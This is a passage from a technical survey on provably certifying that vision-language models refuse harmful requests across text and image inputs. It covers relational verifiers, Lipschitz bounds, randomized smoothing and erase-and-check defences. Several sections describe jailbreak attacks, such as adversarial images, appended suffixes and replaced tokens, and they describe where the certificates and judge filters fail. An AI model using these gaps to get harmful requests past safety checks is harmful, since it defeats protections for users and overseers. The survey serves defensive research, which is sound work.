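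*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) turns this idea into a verifier called RACoon. It searches for the weighted average of the runs' lower bounds that gives the strongest proof. It also adjusts the slopes of the ReLU lines in all the runs together, whereas α-CROWN adjusts them for each run separately. The table gives the accuracy each method could guarantee on 20 MNIST digits or 10 CIFAR10 photographs at a time. "Input links only" is an earlier relational method that connects the runs at the input but not inside the network.

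| Network | Separate runs | Input links only | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 38.5% | 48% | 54% |
| MNIST, certified training | 74.5% | 75% | 89% |
| CIFAR10, ordinary training | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| CIFAR10, certified training | 17% | 17% | 39% |

The four rows use different perturbation budgets, so results can be compared only within a row. RACoon took less than 12 seconds on average for each group of images. Banerjee and Singh concede that RACoon may fail to prove true properties and doesn't scale to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

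This could matter for multimodal models, because an attacker may attach one adversarial image to many harmful requests. Even if every request has some image that gets past the refusal, there may be no single image that works for all of them. A joint proof could then limit how many requests one image unlocks. The runs would share all the neurons of the image encoder, which is the situation RACoon exploits, but the different texts would make the runs diverge inside the language model.

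### Splitting on the difference

RABBit, also from 2024, added branch and bound to the verification of universal perturbations. It splits on whether a ReLU is on or off in one of the runs. Fukuda and colleagues' proposed verifier, SABRE, instead splits on whether the difference at a neuron is positive or negative.

In the toy network, splitting on the signs of the two ReLU input differences, Δ₁ − Δ₂ and Δ₁ + Δ₂, gives four cases that together tighten the bound from 0.03 to the true value of 0.02. If a ReLU's inputs differ by d, its outputs differ by at most d when d is positive and by at most 0 when d is negative. When both differences are positive, the gap is therefore at most (Δ₁ − Δ₂) + (Δ₁ + Δ₂) = 2Δ₁, which can't exceed 0.02. When only one is positive, the gap is at most that difference, which also can't exceed 0.02. When neither is positive, the gap is at most 0.

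The SABRE study covers 817 global robustness problems. RABBit targets a different property, so the comparison uses an adapted version of its splitting strategy. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by single-run splits | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
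| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Total | | 817 | 115 | 93 | 204 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours per problem. That is progress over the 14% that RaVeN solved alone, but most problems remained unsolved on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons.

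On CIFAR, single-run splits did better, mainly when the two images could differ by only 1/256 per value. In that setting they added 16 solved problems, and SABRE added 5. At 3/256, single-run splits added 4 and SABRE added 8. Fukuda and colleagues point out that the CIFAR network has many more undecided ReLUs than the other image networks, so each split on a small difference achieves little. SABRE also solved far fewer problems when more inputs were uncertain. In a separate test on 45 problems, it solved 41 when an eighth of the input values could vary and 24 when all of them could.

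SABRE is incomplete because it never fixes whether a ReLU is on or off. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate neurons, so its output is always 0. If x can be positive or negative and differs by 0.1 between the two runs, SABRE bounds the difference in each neuron's output only to between 0 and 0.1. It therefore can't rule out a gap of 0.1 in the final output, and it can't tighten the bounds because it has no differences left to split.

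The word "global" is also too strong for the image benchmarks. Their input set is a box around one chosen image, in which each pixel value may change by at most 12/256. The inputs to both runs can vary, but the proof covers only pairs of images within that box. For channel consistency, the equivalent would be a proof for one request in one font at one position, with slight changes in shade.

### Writing the comparison as a network

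The two auxiliary networks that Boetius and Leue use would let a verifier for single runs check many different global properties. One, here called the generator, produces the inputs to the copies of f, and the other, the checker, tests their outputs. For global robustness, the generator takes an input x and a change τ, and outputs x and x′, where x′ is x + τ clipped to the permitted range. The checker computes δ − |f(x) − f(x′)|, which is negative exactly when the property fails. The generator, the copies and the checker form one network, and the verifier has to prove that this network's output is never negative.

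Both auxiliary networks consist of exact operations such as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The same construction handles monotonicity (raising one input never raises the output), fairness and limits on how fast the output changes. Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, but they suggest α,β-CROWN as a verifier because it accepts networks of arbitrary structure.

In principle, a ReLU network can replace the text renderer. For a font whose characters all have the same width, the generator has 95 switches at each position in the line, one per printable character. It multiplies each character's picture by its switch and adds the results. When one switch is 1 and the others are 0, it draws exactly that character. The same method works for the text run, where switches for the tokens select rows of the embedding table.

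But the generator's inputs have to fill a box, so the verifier must also consider switches at 0.5, which draw a grey blend of two letters. A ReLU network can't round the switches to 0 or 1, because its output is continuous. The checker also receives the generated inputs, so it can accept every pair in which some switch is more than 0.001 away from both 0 and 1, or in which a place doesn't have exactly one switch on. Blends with every switch within 0.001 of 0 or 1 remain, so the verifier proves slightly more than necessary, but the proof covers every real rendering.

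The definition also requires both runs to use the same input format. A format with room for a text and an image, either of which can be empty, meets this requirement. Tokens complicate the drawing because they vary in length, so a letter's position depends on the tokens before it. The generator can handle this by multiplying switches. If switches a and b are each 0 or 1, their product is ReLU(a + b − 1).

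Size is a much bigger problem. Encoding ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 1.28 million switches, over eight times as many uncertain inputs as the VGG16 benchmark has, and the network to verify would contain two copies of a full multimodal model.

### No matching neurons

Difference tracking works because the same neuron has similar values in both runs. This is no longer true when one run receives a ten-token sentence and the other receives an image of that sentence. The image first passes through an encoder and a projector, whose neurons have no counterparts in the text run.

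The language model is the same in both runs, but it processes ten vectors for the text and perhaps 576 for the image. A verifier could pair the first token with the first patch, but that patch is the top left corner of the picture and is probably blank.

Even a sensible pairing helps little if the paired values can be far apart. In the single-ReLU example, if x and x′ can each be anywhere between 0 and 1, their difference can be as large as 1, and tracking it gives the same bound as treating the runs separately.

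The two runs have one position in common, the last one before the answer begins, where the model computes the probabilities of its first output token. A verifier could compare them there. But attention brings information from all earlier positions into that position, so the verifier still has to bound how ten tokens and 576 patches affect it.

Relational methods suit comparisons within one channel much better than comparisons across channels. Two images of the same request at slightly different brightness, or before and after compression, pass through the same neurons with similar values. Proving that such pairs get the same verdict would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the typed request gets that verdict too.

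### A proof in two parts

A different approach is to cut the model at the point where the image vectors enter the language model. Let u be the vectors for a typed text and v the vectors for its image, and let g be everything after the cut, with the probability of a refusal as its output. The proof needs two premises:

- The encoder and projector place v within a distance ρ of u.
- The function g is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L × d.

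The refusal probabilities for the text and the image then differ by at most Lρ. For example, if ρ = 0.002 and L = 5, the gap is at most 0.01, so a model that refuses the text with probability 0.99 refuses the image with probability at least 0.98. The verifier would not have to match individual neurons, and it could check the encoder and the language model separately.

### How far an image is from its text

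The distance has to be defined between sequences of different lengths. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, which meets this requirement. Each of the ten token vectors gets a weight of 1/10, and each of the 576 patch vectors gets a weight of 1/576. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn one set into the other.

However, a set of vectors has no order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so the distance between the two sentences is zero if the vectors carry no position. Many current models add position only inside the attention layers and treat the two sentences differently, so no finite L fits these models. Attaching a position to each vector solves this, but someone then has to decide which of the 576 patch positions correspond to the ten token positions.

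The vector lengths given earlier suggest that ρ is large. Moving a vector by a distance d changes its length by at most d, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the difference between the average lengths. This difference is about 38.9 for LLaVA-1.5 and 3.8 for GLM-4.1V, the smallest of the four models. These are averages over many inputs, so a particular picture of text could be closer to its typed version.

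For one short request, a developer can find ρ exactly by running the encoder on each of the 43,429 possible positions. But a computer that can do this could also run the whole model on those images, which would make the two-part proof unnecessary. The proof is useful only for sets too large to enumerate, where a verifier has to bound the encoder. Most encoders are transformers, which are hard to verify even when tiny.

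Cutting the model at a later layer might reduce ρ, since patch vectors resemble word vectors from the middle layers more than those in the token table. But the evidence for this is that the vectors point in similar directions, which doesn't limit the distance between them. With a later cut, the verifier would also have to bound the early language layers, not just the encoder.

### How fast the output can change

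The second premise is false for standard attention if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that no finite L exists in that case under any of the usual distance measures.

Attention can amplify a small change in its input by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose three positions hold the single numbers x, s and −s, and the attention score between two positions is the product of their numbers. The output at the first position is an average of the three numbers, with weights proportional to e^(x²), e^(sx) and e^(−sx). At x = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. If x then moves slightly, the output moves (2s² + 1)/3 times as far. That factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

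Real inputs are bounded, because pixel values and token tables are finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore treats this restriction as insignificant in practice, and cites a proof that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set. This is correct, but a certificate also needs L to be small. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the bound for attention grows with input size and sequence length. Images raise the bound in both ways, because they produce larger vectors and many more of them.

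Depth makes the problem worse because the layers' constants multiply. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so even if the added part has a constant of only 1, the layer can have a constant of 2. For 32 such layers, the product is L ≈ 4.3 billion, and a gap of 0.01 would then require ρ to be about 2 × 10⁻¹². The true L is probably much smaller, but the verifier can only use a value it can prove.

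Changing the attention formula can help with part of this. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* reports that scoring two positions by the distance between their vectors, instead of their product, gives a finite L for inputs of any size.

But no formula can make L small for a useful model, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. Suppose the model refuses a ten-token request with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 once one token is swapped for a harmless one. For LLaVA-1.5 embeddings of average length, the swap moves one token in ten by at most 2.2, so the Wasserstein distance between the two requests is at most 0.22. L must therefore be at least 0.98/0.22, or about 4.5. With ρ = 38.9, the two-part proof would only bound the gap between the two refusal probabilities by a number over 170, although probabilities can differ by at most 1.

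The proof still fails after allowing for the rescaling inside these models. If all vectors have length 1, a patch vector at right angles to a token embedding is 1.41 away from it, while two tokens are at most 2 apart. L is then at least 4.9, and the allowed gap is still about 7.

The limit on L concerns refusals. For harm, L could be 0, because a perfectly safe model has a harm probability of 0 everywhere, but proving this would already prove joint safety. For refusals, a guaranteed gap of 0.01 means the encoder must place the picture of a request about a hundred times closer to the request's text than that text is to the same text with one word changed.

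## Certifying the image channel by adding noise

The two-part proof in the previous section needed a small limit on how fast a network's output can change, and no such limit is provable for a large model. Randomized smoothing gets one by changing the system so that it runs the model on many copies of each image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common verdict. Two nearby images have almost the same noisy copies, so for any network, the share of copies that receive each verdict can't change much between them.

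### The vote and its radius

The method adds a random number to every pixel value. Each number is drawn independently from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 is strong enough to push about a third of the values in a mid-grey picture outside that range.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of image x gets the verdict "harmless". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, the majority verdict is the same for every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

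R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

(This is a different Cohen from the author of the runway study.) Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a radius of 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst network consistent with p, which here means the worst one that gives "harmless" on 90% of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image in some direction, that network divides the space of images by a flat boundary at right angles to the direction, with "harmless" on one side and "harmful" on the other. Noise along any single direction is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so 90% of the copies are on the harmless side only if the boundary is 1.28σ, or 0.64, away from x. After a move of less than 0.64, the image is still on the harmless side, and so are more than half of its noisy copies.

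For a move of length r, the same argument shows that "harmless" keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the votes.

### From a count to a guarantee

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method runs the network on n noisy copies of the image and counts how many it labels "harmless". The Clopper–Pearson bound turns this count into a lower limit on p that is wrong with probability at most α. Suppose 95 of 100 copies are labeled "harmless" and α = 0.001. If p were 0.845, a count of 95 or more would happen only about once in a thousand tries, so 0.845 is the lower limit. At σ = 0.5, this limit gives a radius of 0.51, compared with 0.82 if p were known to be exactly 0.95.

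A verifier of this kind is therefore sound only with a stated confidence, but raising that confidence reduces the radius only slightly. If 10,000 copies all agree, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the radius from 1.60 to 1.43.

Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the most common class, then use 100,000 fresh copies to bound that class's probability. A safety certificate can skip the guess because the only verdict worth certifying is "harmless".

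### Why it works for large models

The theorem assumes nothing about the network, which may even sample its answers at random. It therefore holds for models with attention, layer normalisation and token-by-token generation, which made the bounds in earlier sections so loose. Certifying a model only requires running it, so an outsider could certify a commercial model through its public interface, as long as the company doesn't change the model in the meantime.

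In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified ResNet-50, a classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs, in 110 seconds per image. They reported that no other certified defence had been shown to work on ImageNet at the time. The table gives the share of photographs that the smoothed network classified correctly with at least the stated radius:

| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 44% |
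| 0.5 | 46% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the network less accurate. Later training methods improved these results somewhat. For example, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the best result at a radius of 0.5 from 49% (with σ = 0.25) to 56%.

These networks had been trained on noisy images, which matters a lot. At σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of a 336-by-336-pixel image typically lies a distance of 291 from the original, so an ordinary network's training data contains nothing like it. The theorem still holds for such a network, but the votes may be wrong or split. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as the practical way to avoid training a network from scratch. Denoised smoothing puts a noise-removing network in front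 of the original one.

### The ceiling on the radius

The radius has an upper limit even when every copy gets the same verdict. The probability of n "harmless" verdicts in a row is pⁿ, so the lower limit on p is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Copies, all "harmless" | Lower limit on p | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
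| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

This explains the sudden drop to 0% at a radius of 2 in the ImageNet results. (The paper's summary table credits σ = 0.5 with 19% at that radius, but its detailed results show that the figure belongs to σ = 1.)

Changing one pixel from white to black moves the image a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is more than a certificate from 10,000 unanimous copies covers. Covering it would take about 26,000 copies. The written request from earlier is at a distance of 55 from the blank canvas, and covering that would take about 10^2,609 copies. With stronger noise, 10,000 copies could be enough, but σ would have to be 17, and pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

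### Turning answers into votes

A vision-language model answers in sentences, and it rarely gives exactly the same answer to different noisy copies of an image. If each distinct answer counted as a class, no class would get a majority. Seferis and colleagues solve this by passing every answer to a judge, which labels it "harmful" or "harmless". The model and the judge together form a classifier with two classes, so the theorem applies.

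The experiment used LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) as the judge. The 40 harmful prompts came from an earlier study of attacks that alter an image until the model complies with a request it would normally refuse. The text stayed fixed while noise with σ = 0.5 was added to up to 10,000 copies of the image.

On average, 100 copies gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and half of the radius from 10,000. The smaller radius is mostly a statistical effect of using fewer copies, since the ceilings in the table above have almost the same ratios, 61% and 47%. Certified accuracy, here the share of prompts with a "harmless" certificate of a given radius, was also about 15% lower with 80 to 100 copies than with 10,000. The abstract says that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples are enough "with minimal loss", which seems to understate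 the loss, since the radius halves.

The paper gives detailed results for four prompts, one of which failed to certify because most of the answers were harmful. No choice of σ or n can validly certify a model that usually complies. A few copies were enough to predict this failure without a full run. Llama 3.2, a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, gave more consistently harmless answers, and its radius depended on the number of copies in a similar way.

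On four A100 graphics processors, certification took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. At that last rate, the 26,000 copies needed to cover one pixel would take over 16 minutes. The short times depend on running many copies in parallel, and 100 copies still require about 100 times the computation of one answer. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that a busy service may already be using its processors for other users' requests.

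These results are impressive compared with those for the tiny transformers in the verification contests, because they apply to a complete model that generates text. Seferis and colleagues also claim to defend provably against state-of-the-art attacks, but this holds only for attacks inside the certified radius. The common limit of 8/255 per value allows a distance of 18 on a 336-by-336-pixel image, which is eleven times the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 copies at this noise level.

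They also propose the method for robots, where each possible command is a class, and for general questions, where a judge groups answers with the same meaning into a class. The theorem needs classes that stay fixed throughout the vote, but the judge's groups might not. If the judge considers answer A equivalent to B, and B to C, but not A to C, the groups depend on which answer came first.

### What the certificate leaves out

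Each certificate applies to only one text input, so if the user changes a word, the developer has to run the whole procedure again. Certifying against changes to the text requires a different kind of noise, because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

The certificate covers only the majority verdict on noisy copies, not the model's reply to the clean image. A model could give a harmful answer to the clean image and harmless answers to nearly all noisy copies, and the certificate would still be correct. An attacker can therefore find an image inside the radius that makes the ordinary model comply. A developer gets the guarantee only by deploying the vote itself, which requires running the model on many noisy copies for every request.

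Even then, a single reply may be harmful. Suppose all 10,000 copies of the original image were harmless. The vote-share formula limits how often a noisy copy of a changed image can lead to a harmful answer:

| Distance from the original image | Harmful answers, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 1.0 | 12% |
| 1.6 | 50% |

If the property requires a harm probability below 1%, the usable radius is therefore less than 0.5.

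The deployed system can only estimate the vote from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the vote nearly even, so that the system often returns no decision. A safety system can refuse the request when this happens, but attackers could then use this to block legitimate requests.

The vote needs the judge at run time, so the same judge could instead check the model's single reply and block it if it is harmful. This filter gives a stronger guarantee than smoothing against any harm the judge recognises, because it works for every text and image. Smoothing is more useful when the verdict itself is the output, as with a robot's command or a guard model's label.

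Under strong noise, the model may also give a harmless answer only because it can't identify what is in the picture, so a unanimous vote doesn't show that it would recognise and refuse a harmful photograph.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The theorem applies exactly to the judge's verdicts. To draw a conclusion about real harm, Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge is wrong with probability ε, and equally often in both directions. If q is the probability of a "harmless" verdict and p the true probability of a harmless answer, then

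q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

For example, q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 give p = 0.875. Symmetric errors pull q towards one half, so when q is above one half, p is at least as large as q. They conclude that a judge with an unknown error rate below one half is harmless, and that the uncorrected radius remains valid.

This conclusion requires the judge's errors to be symmetric. Suppose the judge misses 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If it calls 55% of the answers harmless, the true harmless share is (0.55 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.44. The judge's overall error rate is only 11%, but the method would certify that most answers are harmless when most are harmful.

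A better correction uses two error rates. If the judge misses a share m of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

p = (q − m)/(1 − m − f)

When f is unknown, setting it to 0 gives a safe lower limit on p. The correction matters most when the vote is close. With m = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, an observed rate of 0.6 gives p = 0.5 and no radius. After 10,000 unanimous verdicts, the correction only reduces the radius from 1.60 to 1.57, because a judge that catches 80% of harmful answers would almost certainly have flagged some if they were common.

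But m has to be the miss rate for answers to this prompt. A judge could catch 99% of harmful answers on a benchmark and still miss every answer that presents working ransomware as a backup tool. For a prompt that produces such answers, m is 1, and 10,000 unanimous verdicts are no evidence of safety. The judge in these experiments saw only the answer, without the prompt or the image, which makes such misses more likely.

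### Certificates for CLIP

Researchers applied smoothing to CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, before anyone applied it to a model that writes answers. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of descriptions such as "a picture of a ship" and choosing the best match. The user writes the descriptions, so every change of wording creates a new classifier that needs its own certificates.

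In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to reuse results from known wordings when certifying a new one. Their first method compares the predictions for the new and known wordings on 10,000 noisy copies of the image. If the predictions differ on less than 1% of the copies, it subtracts an upper limit on the difference from the known wording's p. For example, if that p was at least 0.95 and the predictions differ at most 1% of the time, the new p is at least 0.94. Only about 30% of the images had a known wording this similar, so for the version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, the method was at best 1.7 times as fast as starting afresh, and slightly slower at the highest noise level.

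The second method works much better. The vectors of the noisy images don't depend on the wording, so a computer can store all 100,000 and compare them with any new description. This reduced the time per image from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds and gave exactly the same certificates. The speedup is a factor of 46, although Nirala and colleagues call it roughly two orders of magnitude. The stored vectors take up hundreds of megabytes per image.

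A third method replaces the stored vectors with a bell curve fitted to them and is 137 times as fast as the standard procedure, but it sometimes overestimated the radius. Lowering p by 1% prevented these overestimates in tests, though nobody has proved that it always does.

Nirala and colleagues used CLIP without training it on noisy images, and its certified accuracy fell considerably at higher noise levels. They also measured distances after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides pixel values by about 0.27, so a radius of 1 in their results is about 0.27 in ordinary pixel units. They acknowledge that CLIP's robustness on the original images is quite limited.

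Storing vectors would help less with a model like LLaVA. Its image vectors don't depend on the prompt either, so a developer could reuse them for several requests. But the language model, which makes up most of LLaVA, would still have to process every noisy copy for each request.

### Certifying only the encoder

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies the encoder's output vector instead of a verdict. The smoothed encoder returns the average vector over many noisy copies of the image. The paper proves that this vector keeps pointing in roughly the same direction when an attacker changes the image. This resembles the first half of the two-part proof, except that it compares an image with a changed version of itself instead of with a text.

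The guarantee depends on a score S, computed from the average cosine similarity c between the vectors of the noisy copies and the vector of the clean image:

S = (1 + c)/2

If the attacker moves the image by at most r, and Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than r/σ, the smoothed vector's cosine similarity to the clean vector is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1

For example, c = 0.8 gives S = 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the similarity is still at least 0.57 after a change of 0.25, and at least 0.5 after a change of 0.30.

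Ordinary encoders have low scores because they weren't trained on noise. Xia and colleagues add a small network before the encoder to remove noise and another after it to correct the vectors, without changing the encoder itself. At σ = 0.5, this improved the average radius within which the similarity provably stays above 0.5:

| Encoder | Without the added networks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 |
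| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 |

The evaluation used 2,500 ImageNet photographs from the same 50 classes as the training images, so results on other pictures may be worse.

These figures come from a score estimated with 10,000 copies, so a strict certificate must also allow for sampling error. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) at α = 0.001 would lower S by 0.019. In the example above, this reduces the radius from 0.30 to 0.25.

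The guarantee extends to the prediction when a simple final step compares the vector with fixed alternatives. On ImageNet classification, the average certified radius for CLIP was 0.82, compared with 0.83 for ordinary smoothing. Matching photographs to captions was much harder because many captions have similar vectors. SigLIP 2 chose the right caption for 67.7% of the photographs, but with σ = 0.25, its choice was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.25 for only 20.6%.

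No such extension exists for a language model. A cosine similarity of 0.5 allows an angle of 60 degrees, so a verifier would have to prove that the model refuses for every image vector within that angle. The certificate also covers a single vector that summarizes the whole image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 separate patch vectors. The verifier would need to limit the lengths of these vectors too, because cosine similarity ignores length.

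Xia and colleagues don't attempt this proof, which they consider difficult and resource-intensive, and test complete models instead. In one attack on LLaVA-1.5, the defence raised the share of correct captions from 1% to 63% and cut the share that matched the attacker's target from 93% to 3%. However, the attacks could change every pixel value by 16/255, an ℓ2 distance of up to 37, which is more than 100 times the average certified radius at the noise level used. The defence also averaged only eight noisy copies, whereas the theorem is about the exact average. So the certificates don't explain these good test results. The tasks were captioning, classification and question answering, and none tested whether the models refuse harmful requests.

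### Limits in high dimensions

The formula for the radius doesn't contain the number of pixels, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can even have larger radii, because they remain recognisable under stronger noise. If an image is enlarged to four times its width and height, each old pixel becomes a block of 16. Averaging a block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large. But the same visible change now affects 16 times as many values, so its ℓ2 distance is also four times as large. The certificate therefore covers the same visible changes as before.

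The number of pixels matters when the attacker may change all of them. Spread evenly over the 338,688 values of a 336-by-336-pixel image, a distance of 1.6 allows each value to change by 0.0027, less than one level out of 255. To cover changes of 8/255 in every value, σ would have to be 5.7, even if 10,000 noisy copies all gave the same result. Averaging blocks of 21 by 21 pixels would reduce this noise to about 0.27 but leave only 16 by 16 blocks, far too few to read a written request.

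Certificates for the ℓ∞ distance, which many attacks use, shrink with the square root of the number of values and become too small to be useful. Nirala and colleagues write that this happens for every distance other than ℓ2, but ℓ1 is an exception. The ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes, is never smaller than the ℓ2 distance, so an ℓ2 certificate also guarantees the same radius in ℓ1.

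Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is the only thing known about the network, the set of changes that Gaussian noise can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball. For any change outside the ball, some network with the same p gives a different majority verdict. More computation with the same noise therefore can't change the shape of the certified set. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify other shapes.

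One way to avoid the problem is to add noise to a transformation of the image instead of to its pixels. Seferis and colleagues cite work that does this for geometric changes. Suppose the system rotates each copy of an image by a random angle with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If 10,000 copies all get the same verdict, the formula gives a certified range of 32 degrees in either direction, however many pixels the image has. Rotating a digital image blends neighbouring pixels, so two rotations don't give quite the same result as one rotation by the total angle, and an exact certificate has to allow for that difference.

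## One certificate for text and image together

The image certificates in the previous section apply only when the text is fixed, but a user can change the text and the image in the same request. Covering both also requires a text certificate. For text, researchers delete tokens or replace them at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

### Erasing tokens

A common attack appends odd-looking tokens to a harmful request, which makes the model answer when it would otherwise refuse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, defend against this with erase-and-check, a procedure that uses a safety filter to label prompts as harmful or harmless. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the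 procedure flags the prompt.

If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request, the procedure therefore flags the attacked prompt too. This holds for any filter and any such suffix, so the share of harmful requests with a certificate equals the share that the filter flags without an attack. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, that share was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier whose training data included AdvBench requests.

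The procedure can also cover tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a prompt of 40 tokens, of which up to 20 may come from the attacker:

| Where the attacker's tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. "How do I kill a process in Linux?" is harmless, but without its last few words it becomes "How do I kill". DistilBERT's training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts to reduce such errors. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, the procedure still labeled 97% of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

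The certificate covers only added tokens, because erasing tokens can't restore a word of the request that the attacker has replaced. Erasing also can't undo a slight change to every pixel of an image, so a joint certificate needs a different method for text.

### Replacing tokens at random

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply randomized smoothing to text. They make many noisy copies of a prompt by masking each token or swapping it for a random other token with probability β. The smoothed filter flags the prompt if the base filter flags more than a fraction τ of the copies.

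Let p be that share for the original prompt, and suppose the attacker replaces d tokens. With masking, a noisy copy hides the attack only if the noise masks all d replaced tokens, which happens with probability β^d. Such copies are equally likely before and after the attack. Every other copy of the original shows at least one token that the attacker has removed, so it can no longer occur. In the worst case, all those lost copies were flagged and none of the new ones are. The share of flags is then still at least

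p − (1 − β^d)

For example, with β = 0.25 and p = 0.999, the guaranteed share is 0.249 after one replaced token, 0.062 after two and 0.015 after three.

For other kinds of noise, Chen and colleagues find the worst filter by solving a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy text's weight is its probability before the attack, and its value is its probability after the attack. The worst filter flags texts with a total weight of p and the smallest possible total value. To find it, they add texts in order of their ratio of value to weight, starting with the lowest. For swapped tokens, they prove that the knapsack bound is at least as good as the masking bound but approaches it as the vocabulary grows. With vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, the two are nearly the same.

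These bounds make a majority vote useless at low noise. With β = 0.1, the guaranteed share after one replaced token is at most about 10%, however reliable the filter is. Chen and colleagues therefore set τ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, a value they chose by testing the filters on harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of ordinary chat questions. In a test on six configurations, raising τ to 0.1 reduced the average number of certified replacements to zero.

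A GPT-4o filter with random swaps tolerated 2.02 replaced tokens on average across 50 AdvBench prompts, using a million noisy copies of each. A much larger number would be suspicious because, by the researchers' own annotation, about three replacements usually make these short requests harmless. A filter that provably flags prompts with more replacements than that would often be flagging harmless text.

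The smoothed defences seem to resist more than the certificates guarantee. Attacks with 20 appended tokens and full access to the system broke nearly every deterministic defence, but models with randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of the requests. Chen and colleagues think the noise mainly makes successful attacks harder to find, so they don't treat these figures as evidence of true robustness.

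### Why two certificates don't add up

A certificate for text or image alone holds only if the other input stays fixed. In one toy example, the text is a single token, A or B, and the noise swaps it for the other with probability 0.2. The image gets Gaussian noise with σ = 1. The base filter flags 90% of the noisy copies of a harmful text-image pair, and a majority vote decides the verdict. An attacker can replace A with B, move the image a distance of 1, or do both.

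If only the text changes, the share of copies that show A drops from 80% to 20%. The worst filter flags every copy with A and half of those with B, so its share of flags falls to 20% + 40% = 60%. If only the image moves, the Gaussian formula gives Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%. Both single-channel certificates therefore hold. But if both change, one possible filter behaves like this:

| Noisy text | Share of copies, before | Flagged, before | Share of copies, after | Flagged, after |
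|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 99.7% | 20% | 96.4% |
| B | 20% | 51.0% | 80% | 16.5% |
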